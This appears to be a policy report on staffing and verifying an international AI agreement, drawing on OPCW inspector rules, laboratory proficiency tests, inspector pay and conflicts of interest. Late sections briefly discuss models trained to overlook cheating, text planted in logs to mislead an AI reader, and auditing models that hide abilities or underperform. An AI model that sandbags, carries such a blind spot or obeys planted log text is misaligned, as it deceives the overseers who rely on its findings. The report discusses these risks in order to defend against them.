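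Member states have loosened the rule several times without abolishing it. In 2011, they allowed some contracts to run beyond seven years as a "one-time measure" (OPCW, 2011). Since 2014 they have let the OPCW rehire former inspectors, renewing this permission in 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2024. Under the 2024 terms, the OPCW may rehire former inspectors only if no other qualified candidate is available. They may stay for up to three years and fill at most 20% of inspector posts. The OPCW's *Inspector (P-4) Rehire* vacancy notice requires a break in service before they return. The organisation expects them to mentor newer colleagues and record what they know.

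Gordon and Ward Neiman, the ambassadors of New Zealand and Panama, led five meetings on the rule in late 2023. Most delegations supported modest changes and could agree to let the director-general extend contracts a year at a time, up to three times, for no more than ten people. But some delegations opposed a wider right to rehire former staff because it might further disadvantage under-represented regions, which have fewer former staff to rehire.

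The opponents eventually accepted a limited version. Since March 2025, the director-general has been able to open certain posts to former staff, who may return once for another seven years, according to the OPCW (2025). Normally they must have been away for at least three years, and no more than 20 people may hold such posts at a time. The members will review the arrangement in 2027.

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that rehiring has noticeably improved the organisation's work, but that the seven-year limit still makes it hard to keep the right mix of specialists. The limit also affects the people who train new inspectors and advise member states, so the organisation may lose a trainer when an inspector leaves.

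### The inspectorate today

In 1998 the OPCW expected to employ 211 inspectors. The OPCW (2024) planned for 103 in 2025, out of 471 staff. It needs fewer because members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023, so inspectors no longer have to watch large destruction plants. The OPCW (2025) budget provides for 210 inspections of civilian industry in 2026 and 241 in 2027. Verification accounts for about €33 million of the €83 million budget for 2026.

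If every inspector served seven years, the organisation would have to replace about 15 of the 103 each year to stay the same size. In the year to mid-2025, 11 new inspectors finished their initial training. Rehired inspectors can fill some of the gap, but only for a few years. Initial training has become longer again since 2004. A class of seven completed a 14-week course in November 2020, according to the OPCW (2020).

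After the initial course, inspectors keep training throughout their service. In the year to mid-2025, 25 people took basic courses in Slovakia and Serbia on working around chemical warfare agents. Another 13 inspectors took an advanced course in Slovakia, where they had to collect samples in the presence of real agents and keep a reliable record of who had handled them. Others set up a mobile laboratory in the Czech Republic or practised interviewing witnesses in Geneva. Eighteen inspectors took a course in diplomatic negotiation, which suggests that much of their work involves persuading hosts to give them access.

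The OPCW still depends on member states for much of its training, as it did in 1997. Few places can legally and safely expose trainees to nerve agents, and Britain paid for two of the year's courses. The OPCW also relies on national laboratories to analyse samples off-site.

Inspectors train for challenge inspections and formal investigations of alleged use, the procedures governments designed for suspected cheating. As of July 2025, no state had requested either since the treaty took effect in 1997. Members have instead asked for special missions, for example in Syria, Ukraine and Britain. These missions use many of the same skills, so inspectors have still had real practice.

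### The other half of the system

Each member state's national authority also needs people who can deal with the inspectors. The Preparatory Commission ran courses for these officials in October 1996 and March 1997, before the treaty took effect. Later in 1997 the OPCW offered two more, in Zimbabwe and the Netherlands. It charged 1,000 guilders (about $500) a person, and participants had to pay for their own travel to the host country.

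In India, for example, the national authority (NACWC) and OPCW inspectors divide the work. Indian law gives the inspectors their powers, but an Indian enforcement officer must accompany them and observe everything they check. The amount of a chemical that makes a plant liable to inspection is generally ten times the amount it must declare, so the authority handles paperwork from many small plants that inspectors will never visit. An AI agreement could also use two thresholds, so that states declared many training runs and inspectors concentrated on the largest.

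Officials in national authorities also need regular training, because staff change jobs and chemical companies change what they make. In early 2024 the OPCW ran an online course of almost four weeks on how to submit accurate declarations on time and how to receive and escort inspectors. More recently, the OPCW and Malaysia gave 33 people from 11 countries practical training on inspections, according to Indian Chemical News' *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness*.

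## How national laboratories qualify to analyse chemical weapons samples

OPCW inspectors carry portable instruments and analyse samples on site where they can. Some samples need a full laboratory because only traces of a chemical remain or it has broken down into other compounds. The treaty requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse these samples. The inspected state may keep part of each sample so its own chemists can check the result.

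Using two laboratories in different countries costs more than using one, but their findings are harder to dismiss, especially if neither laboratory knows where the sample came from. If only a rival's laboratory tested the sample, the accused state could say that the rival's chemists had made a mistake or lied. Samples pass through the OPCW's own laboratory near The Hague, which gives them new codes before sending them out (Bekiroğlu Ataş, 2024, *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory*). The OPCW also keeps secret which laboratories worked on which case (OPCW, *Designated Laboratories*).

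With each real sample, a laboratory receives a blank, which is similar material with nothing added, and a control, to which the OPCW has added known chemicals. A laboratory that finds something in the blank has probably contaminated its equipment. One that misses the chemicals in the control might have missed them in the real sample too.

These precautions caused a public dispute in 2018, after the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people, in the samples. The OPCW replied that its staff had put an ingredient of BZ in the control sample.

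### The Finnish project

The method dates from the early 1970s, when diplomats in Geneva were discussing a ban on chemical weapons. Finland, a neutral country without such weapons, started a research project at the University of Helsinki on how to verify a ban. From 1977 the Finnish foreign ministry published the results in a series called the Blue Books. These explained how to prepare and analyse samples, and gave reference data for recognising warfare agents, their ingredients and what they break down into. Chemists in any country could test and criticise the procedures.

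Laboratories may follow the same published procedure and still get different results. Finland therefore organised four international comparison tests and published reports on them between 1990 and 1993. The first examined the procedures laboratories already used. The second and third used samples imitating those from a chemical factory and a military site, and the fourth focused on water and soil. Laboratories in several countries had practised on the same samples by the time states began signing the treaty in January 1993.

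The project became a permanent institute, VERIFIN, in 1994. The OPCW's Preparatory Commission developed the comparisons into official proficiency tests, which began in 1996. VERIFIN still helps run them and has coached laboratories in Africa that want to qualify.

### A test from start to finish

The OPCW usually holds two environmental tests a year, which cover materials such as soil and water. Designated laboratories take turns preparing the samples and reviewing the results. For the 58th test, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, a South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one reviewed the results, according to the OPCW (2026). A test has five steps:

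1. The preparing laboratory devises a scenario, such as a suspected chemical attack, and adds a few relevant chemicals to ordinary material. Dstl's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* (2025) describes months of checks on the samples that Dstl, Britain's defence laboratory, made for the 56th test.
2. Each participant receives six samples, typically two sets of a sample, a blank and a control.
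3. It has 15 days to analyse them and send a report. A Dstl scientist describes working weekends and long hours.
4. It must support every identification with enough data, usually from several kinds of instrument. Bekiroğlu Ataş notes that one or two of the chemicals are often missing from reference databases, so matching against a list is not enough.
5. The reviewing laboratory and OPCW staff grade the reports. Participants discuss the preliminary grades at a meeting and have two weeks to comment. Any laboratory that made an error has to explain the cause and what it has done about it before it may enter again.

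| Grade | Result |
|---|---|
| A | Identified every added chemical |
| B | Identified all but one |
| C | Identified more than half |
| D | Identified fewer than half |
| F | Reported a chemical that was not there (a false positive) |
| F* | Missed the deadline |

A laboratory gets no credit for identifying a chemical unless it also supplies the data to prove it. In the 58th test, Hungary's military laboratory named all seven chemicals but didn't give enough data for any of them, so it got a D. Laboratories need this proof because a government accused of using nerve agent will have its own chemists look for gaps in the report.

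The OPCW punishes false positives most severely because they could lead to a false accusation against a state. Missing a chemical is less serious, since the second laboratory may still find it.

### Winning and losing designation

To become designated, a laboratory needs an accredited quality system and must have taken at least three of the last five tests. Its three most recent grades must be three A's, or two A's and a B, according to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). To stay designated, it normally has to take at least one test each calendar year.

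A laboratory can earn an A by preparing samples or reviewing results. The OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015) also lets it earn one by analysing real samples well, if it identifies the chemicals in the controls. The published grades therefore reveal a little about the confidential work. Eleven laboratories in 11 countries, including China, Iran and the United States, received an A for analysing real samples in place of the 56th, 57th or 58th test.

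The forensic institute of Algeria's gendarmerie shows how quickly a laboratory can win and lose its status. It got a D in 2021 and took the next test as an ungraded trial. Then its grades improved:

| Test | Grade | Last three grades | Status afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52nd (2022) | B | Only two so far | Not designated |
| 53rd (2023) | A | D, B, A | Not designated |
| 54th (2023) | A | B, A, A | Designated in April 2024 |
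| 56th (2024) | B | A, A, B | Still designated |
| 57th (2025) | F | A, B, F | Off the list by March 2026 |

In the 57th test, the institute correctly identified six of the seven chemicals, which would normally earn a B. Two B's in its last three grades would have been enough to suspend it. But it also reported a compound that the evaluators classed as a false positive, so it got an F, according to the OPCW (2025).

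The OPCW's *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2015) shows the difference between a bad grade and a false positive most clearly. Its rules for medical samples are based on the older environmental ones. A laboratory that gets a C or D is suspended, so it keeps its designation but receives no real samples. A laboratory that reports a false positive loses its designation. Algeria's institute did not enter the 58th test and, with two tests a year, can't collect three new grades before 2027.

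### The network in 2026

In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories in 24 states, four of them suspended. Based on the published grades, the suspended laboratories appear to be one of India's two and the only ones in Japan, Poland and Romania. That left 25 that could receive real samples, down from 29 in August 2024. The network had still grown since July 2019, when the OPCW (2019) counted 22 designated laboratories, four of them suspended.

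Europe, counting Russia and Türkiye, has 15 of the 29 laboratories. Ten are elsewhere in Asia, two are in the United States, and Australia and Brazil have one each. Africa now has none. Algeria's institute had been the first African laboratory to be designated since 2006, according to the OPCW's *The Programme to Strengthen Cooperation with Africa on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), and for a short time every OPCW regional group had a designated laboratory.

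Cost probably explains much of the imbalance. A laboratory needs expensive instruments and has to keep specialists in practice for years, although its country may never have a chemical attack to investigate. For medical tests, the OPCW supplies the samples free, but participants pay for the analysis.

Britain has funded a project since 2019 to help African laboratories qualify. Nigeria's food and drug laboratory got a D in the 56th test, where it reported six of the eight chemicals but proved only one. It proved five of seven in the 57th test for a C, and six of seven in the 58th for a B. Two A's after the B would meet the grade requirement. Morocco's police laboratory identified all seven chemicals in the 58th test, but as an ungraded trial participant. Laboratories from Kenya and Tanzania also took that test as a trial. The Kenyan laboratory proved three chemicals and the Tanzanian laboratory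 proved none.

The overall results vary a good deal from test to test:

| Regular participants | 56th test (2024–25) | 57th test (2025) | 58th test (2025–26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| F (false positive) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F* (late) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 17 | 25 |

Many designated laboratories take only one test a year, so each test has different participants. Scores also depend on which chemicals the organisers choose. In the 56th test, 16 of the 23 regular participants that sent reports missed the same chemical, and only the seven that found it got A's (OPCW, 2025). If the organisers had left that chemical out, five more laboratories would have had perfect scores. The changes in scores therefore do not show that laboratories got worse in the summer of 2025 and then recovered.

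### Adding toxins

The OPCW is now trying to extend its tests to biological toxins. It began with seven exercises between 2016 and 2022, then held one trial test with saxitoxin, a shellfish poison (OPCW, 2025), and another with ricin, which comes from castor beans (OPCW, 2026). Ricin is a protein hundreds of times heavier than a nerve agent molecule, so chemists need different methods to identify it.

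| | Saxitoxin trial | Ricin trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | August 2024 to March 2025 | August 2025 to March 2026 |
| Laboratories nominated | 28, from 21 states | 31, from 23 states |
| Withdrew after receiving samples | None reported | 3 |
| Graded participants | 25 | 26 |
| Grades | 22 A, 1 B, 1 D, 1 F | 21 A, 3 B, 2 D |
| False positives | 4 | 0 |

Of the 31 laboratories that states nominated for the ricin test, 68% finished with an A. The share was 81% among graded laboratories, but that excludes three that withdrew after seeing the samples and two that switched to ungraded trial status, one of which never sent a report. Taking part was voluntary and had no effect on designation, so a laboratory in difficulty had little reason to continue and risk a bad grade. An official test would need stricter rules on leaving.

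Ten years after the first exercise, the OPCW still has no official toxin test, even though it already had experienced staff, willing laboratories and a grading system to copy. A new body testing AI laboratories could not assume it would move faster.

### Blind tests for chips and models

The OPCW's method depends on the organisers knowing the right answer, because they added the chemicals to the samples, and on that answer staying right. Thiodiglycol, which mustard gas breaks down into, was in all three of the latest environmental tests. Laboratories had good reason to expect it, but they still had to find it in a dirty sample and prove it was there.

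Chip examination meets both conditions fairly well. Organisers could send each laboratory a chip and a design file with secret changes, as the Bochum researchers did among themselves, and an unchanged file as the blank. They could move the changes for every test, and each generation of chips stays in use for years. On the OPCW's scale, the Bochum team would have earned an A on three of its chips and a C on the newest, where it found seven of ten changes. This assumes its analysts rejected all 517 false alarms, because reporting even one would have earned an F.

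A 15-day limit would restrict the test to a small part of a modern chip. At the Bochum team's speed, one microscope could photograph just under ten square millimetres in that time, or about 1% of an H200 processor. Organisers could test firmware checks much more cheaply by loading unapproved firmware onto some of the chips.

Compute accountants could take a similar test. A data centre would save its logs and power readings while running a known mix of work, sometimes including a hidden training run, and the laboratories would have to identify what it had been running. The organisers would need access to a large cluster, but only once for each set of recordings.

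The method suits model auditing less well. Organisers could turn AISI's exercise with underperforming models into a graded test, and give an F to any auditor who reported a hidden ability in an ordinary model. But they would know only about the abilities they had hidden, because nobody can prepare a model whose limits are known in advance. A laboratory could therefore find everything the organisers had hidden and still badly underestimate what a real model can do.

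For that part, several laboratories could test the same model and compare results, as chemists did in the Finnish tests and the network of AI institutes has begun to do. Agreement is weaker evidence than a correct answer, since the laboratories may all have missed the same thing. Auditing tests also go out of date quickly, as the Zero Energy range did, and replacing them would cost far more than making a chemical test sample by adding thiodiglycol to soil.

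The blanks and controls would be easier to copy. An AI inspectorate could check a laboratory during a real case by adding a chip with a known change to the batch from the inspection. To avoid a dispute like the one over Salisbury, the inspectorate could give every party an encrypted list of the planted items beforehand and release the key afterwards.

A laboratory that has the skill to pass a proficiency test can still lie on its government's orders. Most of the OPCW's designated laboratories belong to armed forces or defence research bodies, including those of the United States, China, Russia and Iran. The OPCW accepts the risk and relies on using more than one laboratory for each sample. An AI treaty could do the same. An American weapons laboratory such as Sandia might examine chips if a Chinese laboratory examined others from the same batch. If their findings disagreed, the other parties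 would at least know that they needed a third analysis.

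## Hiring, paying and trusting AI inspectors

The people who know most about training and testing advanced AI work for the companies that an inspectorate would check. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that senior machine learning engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, while inspectors at the OPCW and the IAEA earn $80,000 to $130,000. They add that earlier treaty organisations recruited from fields where private employers competed less for staff.

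### What inspectors and AI engineers earn

The estimate for inspectors is about right. The IAEA pays a base salary, set by the International Civil Service Commission (ICSC), plus an adjustment for the local cost of living. ICSC's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories* starts at $71,335 for grade P-3 in 2026. The IAEA vacancy notice *Safeguards Inspector (Radioanalyst)(P3)* lists an adjustment of $35,382, which brings the total to about $107,000. The OPCW offered about $126,000 for a P-4 post in its inspectorate in 2025. IAEA pay is also free of income tax, so an engineer in California would have to earn roughly $160,000 before tax to take home the same amount as the P-3 inspector.

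The range for AI engineers is harder to check because companies pay much of it in shares. A 2026 vacancy at Anthropic, *Research Engineer, Search and Knowledge Post-Training*, offers a salary of $500,000 to $850,000, and full-time staff also get shares. Some specialists earn less. In January, Anthropic advertised for an alignment researcher at $315,000 to $340,000 plus shares. At OpenAI, share awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. A few huge awards may have pulled up that average, but total pay of $3 million for a senior engineer is believable.

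Government testing institutes pay somewhere in between. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* vacancy (2026) offers £65,000 to £145,000. Nearly half of the top figure is a "technical allowance" on top of a £74,605 civil service salary. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* vacancy, for the US testing centre, offers up to $197,200.

| Pay per person | Who earns it | Yearly pay for 150 inspectors |
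|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | Treaty inspectors, low estimate | $12 million |
| $130,000 | Treaty inspectors, high estimate | $19.5 million |
| $197,200 | US testing centre, top of the advertised range | $30 million |
| $500,000 | Senior frontier engineers, low estimate | $75 million |
| $850,000 | Anthropic research engineer, top of the advertised salary | $128 million |
| $3 million | Senior frontier engineers, high estimate | $450 million |

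These totals leave out travel, equipment and pensions. The highest is several times the OPCW's budget, but only about a ninth of the $4 billion that the chips for the example training run would cost. Governments that badly wanted an agreement could afford that total. Getting many member states to approve a salary 28 times that of a nuclear inspector would be harder, given that the OPCW's members once refused to provide any new money for training.

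AISI's allowance is a more realistic model, because it raises pay for scarce specialists without changing everyone else's. AISI has hired former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some people will accept a large pay cut for work they find important or interesting. The US centre has had more trouble hiring. NIST hires its cyber testers under special rules for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". It also requires applicants for at least one of these jobs to hold a top-secret clearance already, which excludes most people at AI companies. Established inspectorates sometimes need more candidates too. In 2026 the OPCW reopened applications for its head of verification, at about $191,000 a year, to attract more of them, according to its *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)*.

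### Which jobs need frontier researchers

Not all of an inspectorate's 150 staff would need the skills to train models at OpenAI. The IAEA does not staff its inspections only with nuclear physicists. Applicants for its *Senior Safeguards Analyst (State Declarations)(P5)* vacancy can have a degree in accounting. Its *Instrumentation Engineer(P3)* vacancy is open to electrical engineers and pays about $109,000 a year, and technicians also work on the monitoring equipment. Most compute accounting and some chip forensics could be divided among different kinds of staff in the same way.

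| Task | Suitable background |
|---|---|
| Counting chips, fitting seals, replacing faulty meters | Data-centre and electronics technicians |
| Installing and calibrating power meters and network taps | Electrical and network engineers |
| Comparing declarations with purchases, logs and electricity bills | Auditors and forensic accountants |
| Taking chips apart and checking firmware | Semiconductor failure analysts and hardware security engineers |
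| Repeating parts of a training run, judging an odd utilisation figure | Engineers who have run large training clusters |
| Designing model tests, looking for hidden abilities | Frontier researchers, with specialists in cyberattacks or biology |

If 15 of the 150 inspectors need a frontier salary of $850,000 and the rest earn $107,000, the total is about $27 million a year, which is less than paying everyone at the top of the US centre's range. If those 15 cost $3 million each, the total is still only about $59 million. The one-in-ten share is a guess. An agreement that limited what models can do would need more researchers than the reference case, which only requires states to declare large training runs.

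This division of labour makes the pay problem manageable, but the inspectorate still depends on very few people. Technicians can report that a building used too much power, but someone who has run a large cluster has to judge whether the operator's explanation is plausible. If only 15 people can do that and they come from three companies in one country, other governments will doubt their conclusions whatever the inspectorate pays them.

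### Conflicts of interest

The US government has already had trouble over a tester's former employer. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead its testing centre. It replaced him almost immediately with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a department official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials removed Burns after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

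Fall resigned three months later, although a Commerce official told reporters that his appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration was planning in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by early November the centre's staff were reporting to the White House, and that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The halt was recent, since the centre had assessed a Chinese model released in August. A Chinese official would probably worry more about a tester who answers to the president's staff than about one who used to work at Anthropic.

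People also move from government to industry. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the US centre when it was still the AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. A tester who hopes to do the same has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

Refusing to hire from frontier developers would exclude most of the people who have trained a very large model. The OPCW took the opposite approach and required its industry inspectors to have worked in chemical plants. But the chemical industry has thousands of companies, so the OPCW can easily send inspectors to plants that have no connection with their former employers. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they compete directly, so a former Google engineer would not be a neutral inspector at Google or at OpenAI.

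Former employees of AI companies may also still own shares in them. OpenAI's average share award for 2025 was worth about 14 years of a P-3 nuclear inspector's pay. NIST makes its cyber testers file a confidential statement of their finances within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards. The statement may satisfy NIST, but a foreign government can't see it. A treaty organisation could require inspectors to sell any shares in AI companies and show all parties proof of the sale.

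Cooling-off periods can apply before or after the job. An inspectorate might bar recruits from handling their old employer's case for two years, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so much of what made the recruit valuable could be out of date by then. A ban on joining an AI company for a year after leaving the inspectorate would cost an inspector at least $500,000 in salary, which is more than four years of a P-3 inspector's pay. The inspectorate would have to compensate people for this or accept that fewer would apply.

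A company or government can also second staff, lending them to the inspectorate temporarily. AISI uses secondments as well as direct hires. The inspectorate gets people with current knowledge and may not have to match their salaries, but a secondee's next promotion depends on the organisation that sent them. Secondees from companies are therefore better suited to building tests and teaching colleagues than to deciding whether their employer broke the rules. Government secondees' loyalty to their own side would be less of a problem in a treaty between only the United States and China, because nobody would expect either side's inspectors to be neutral.

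Outside contractors suit short, specialised jobs, such as building a cyber range or imaging a chip. But a firm that tests models for an inspectorate may also want to sell its services to the models' developers. The inspectorate would need to know who a contractor's other clients are and have enough experts of its own to notice bad work.

As a further safeguard, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives each member the list of inspectors in advance and lets it refuse to admit particular people. Under an AI treaty, China could refuse a former NSA employee, and the United States could refuse someone from a Chinese military laboratory. But with so few specialists available, a state could use the same right to keep out everyone capable of detecting a violation. The treaty could limit how many inspectors each state can refuse.

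### Access that reveals secrets

Even an honest, well-paid inspector may see things that the host has good reason to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem makes arms control agreements rare, because a state that learns its rival's weaknesses through inspections may prefer to break the agreement and exploit them.

Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. If the watching state has only its own intelligence to rely on, an agreement can hold when

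(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

This version leaves out a small discount for delay. *λ* is the chance that the arming state succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that its rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two states jointly save by having an agreement, *G* is what the arming state gains by succeeding rather than letting the agreement collapse, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward for compliance that a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

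In an invented example, *λ* is 10%, *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 2. The temptation is then 8, and the agreement holds only if the chance of detection is at least one in three. If satellites and spies give only a one-in-five chance, the watching state needs access to its rival's sites. Access raises *τ*, but it may also improve the watching state's prospects in a conflict. No agreement is possible if every level of access is either too little to deter cheating or too much for the host's safety.

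Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods. They argue that after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it still had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. Navies managed to limit large warships because spies could count them without permission. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

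Three cases can't prove that this trade-off matters more than domestic politics, the explanation other scholars give. Coe and Vaynman also assume in their model that monitoring never produces false alarms, but the power monitors for AI do. They treat inspection costs as negligible, however, which looks reasonable for AI because inspectors' pay is small compared with the price of the chips.

The trade-off is harder for some technologies than for others. Drawing on Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Daley contrasts missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is easy to see and has little other use, while a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon in a building full of commercial secrets. Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces.

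Daley warns that better analysis could extract secrets even from routine data. A long series of simple compliance reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of faults may show how reliable a country's computing is. The host must also consider what a rival could learn from the same data with the AI tools available five years later. It therefore hands over less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement point to that doubt and demand more intrusive monitoring, which makes the host even more nervous.

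Nobody has measured how strong this cycle would be, and better analysis can also reduce the access inspectors need. For example, a power meter on the outside of a building would show when a run started, paused and ended without giving inspectors access to the developer's code. A host might accept revealing that much in return for the same information about its rival.

Managed access is one way to limit what inspectors see. The host and the inspectors agree on restrictions that still let the inspectors do their job. In a challenge inspection, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. So far, only exercises have tested these rules. In a data centre, managed access would work well for counting chips or following cables, but badly for checking what the chips are computing, because the host would most want to hide the records that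 inspectors needed.

Cryptography could help with those records. A zero-knowledge proof lets one side convince another that a statement is true, for example that a run stayed below the threshold, without revealing anything else. Daley accepts that such a proof can limit what a single exchange reveals, provided its assumptions hold. He wants designers to also test what leaks when a rival asks many questions and combines the answers with other intelligence. Researchers have reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that this would work for a whole monitoring system facing a hostile state. A proof also depends on its input data, so inspectors would still have to check that the meters were genuine and no chips were missing from the count.

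### Keeping up with new models

Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed. An AI cycle lasts only 6 to 24 months, and training alone could take up much of it. New IAEA inspectors spent March to August 2026 on a six-month training programme, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* vacancy notice. An AI inspector who took a similar course might finish just as developers released the next generation of models.

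The three skills go out of date at different speeds. Seals and power meters will need only small changes to work on next year's chips, and auditors will still know how to trace an invoice. Methods for recognising training may fail when developers change how chips share work, and model tests can become obsolete within months. An inspectorate could therefore hire technicians, engineers and auditors for long careers and bring in frontier researchers for two or three years at a time. If it adopted the OPCW's seven-year limit on service, most of its staff would have to leave too early, while some researchers could stay after their knowledge was out of date.

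Short contracts work only if people pass on what they know before they leave. An AI inspectorate could make passing on knowledge part of every researcher's job from the first day, as the OPCW does for the former inspectors it rehires.

The rules have to change as quickly as the staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes to its annexes, but it takes about a year by default, even when no state objects. By then, a new AI monitoring method might be half a cycle or more out of date. The parties to an AI treaty could specify what inspectors must establish and let a technical committee choose the method. This would give the committee a lot of power, since a new method might expose secrets that the old one did not. Governments would probably insist on a right to block changes, which a cheating state could use to keep an outdated test in place.

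### Using AI in place of inspectors

AI tools could help a small staff do much more by comparing thousands of declarations with logs and customs records, filtering out false alarms from chip images, and writing new test questions when old ones leak. They are also cheap. Twelve attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest cyber range cost about $2,000, roughly what an IAEA inspector earns in a week.

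Such tools would have many uses in continuous monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a worldwide network that gathers power, chip export and cloud data. Unusual readings would trigger inspections automatically, so no state would have to accuse another. If 100 data centres each had a power meter that took a reading every five minutes, and 1% of readings set off a false alarm, there would be 288 false alarms a day, far more than 150 inspectors could investigate on site. An AI tool could look for innocent explanations and pass on the few alarms that remained, but its results would then determine which states faced an inspection.

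Governments would have good reason to ask who made an AI inspector. The strongest models come from the American companies that an inspectorate would be checking. Neither China nor the United States would let the other's models inspect its data centres. A developer could train its model to overlook a particular sign of cheating, and auditors might not find this even if they had the weights. An inspected company could also plant text in its logs to mislead the model reading them.

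An AI tool needs more trust when it reports finding nothing than when it flags a possible violation. If it flags five minutes of a power record as hidden training, experts from both sides can examine those five minutes. But they can confirm a report that three months of records contain no hidden training only by redoing the work. Harack and colleagues list this uneven burden of proof among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements. AI tools are therefore much safer for finding leads than for declaring a state innocent.

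For the second job, each side could run its own model on the same evidence and compare the results. The two sides could also plant known cases of cheating in the records, as the OPCW does with control samples, and check whether both models find them. This test would expose a careless or crudely biased model, but not one trained to miss a kind of cheating that neither side had thought to plant.

The two sides would still have to agree on where to run the models. The inspected state would want them on its own computers, so that its records never left the building, but the other side would have to trust those computers. A shared machine that both sides had inspected might solve this. Chip examiners and security engineers would have to check that machine, so the inspectorate would still need some of the experts the AI was meant to replace.

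## Proposals for building the expertise before a treaty

Several groups, including the Washington think tank IFP, have plans to train more verification specialists and test their equipment before governments sign an agreement. In August 2026, IFP wrote that, by an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technology for checking how a rival uses its AI chips. It was responding to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for "pacing" automated AI research. IFP takes "pacing" to mean limiting the speed of that research.

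### How long the methods need

Scher and Thiergart wrote their study of verification methods for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that believes powerful AI would most likely kill everyone if developers built it under current conditions. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart concluded that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, with physical inspections the main exception. They also thought giving inspectors more access could often make up for missing technology.

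In the table, the estimates for inspections, monitoring processors and location reports are theirs. The others come from *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, and from Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*.

| Method | How ready it is |
|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Inspectors could start at once if the host let them in |
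| Monitoring processor attached to existing chips | Engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years |
| Location reports from the chips themselves | Chips need better protection against tampering |
| Zero-knowledge proof of which model gave an answer | Far too slow in the past; real-time proofs look increasingly plausible in the coming years |
| Repeating samples of declared work | Researchers have a prototype, but attack tests have not started |

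Some of these estimates are two years old. Scher and Thiergart expected that a determined state could make it difficult to recognise training from power use. The experiments of autumn 2026 have since made this method look more promising, though only on single chips and in simulations. Model testing has improved less. In March 2026, MIRI's *Summary* of the study warned that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

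Inspections may also be less ready than the table suggests. Lucid Computing, a start-up that develops verification equipment, cites a progress report by Amodo, the engineering firm that hosted the chips in two of the recent power experiments. Amodo found significant progress on the algorithms for repeating declared work, but graded physical security, audits and the checking of newly installed network taps "not on track". Inspectors could already count chips, but nobody has worked out in enough detail how they would install a monitor in a rival's data centre and keep it there.

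### An American programme

IFP wants the US testing centre at NIST to lead a consortium with AI developers, chip designers and charitable funders. The consortium would give grants and find hardware for experiments. Researchers struggle to get this hardware. A single rack-scale system can cost over $3 million, and IFP thinks an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions.

The consortium would also run a contest in cheating and detecting it. National institutes and companies would each get a small cluster drawing less than a megawatt, enough for about 500 chips at 2 kilowatts each. They would make mock agreements with each other, such as a promise to run only inference, and install monitors of their own design. Teams could win prizes by breaking an agreement undetected or by proving that another team had broken one.

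IFP accepts that no contest would attract as much effort as a government would put into beating a real treaty. Still, contestants would gain experience that researchers rarely get from attacking only their own designs. Smaller prizes would reward solutions to well-defined problems. IFP cites the precedent of ZPrize, a series of contests that paid out more than $4 million to speed up zero-knowledge cryptography. Average speeds rose between 2.3 and 11.3 times.

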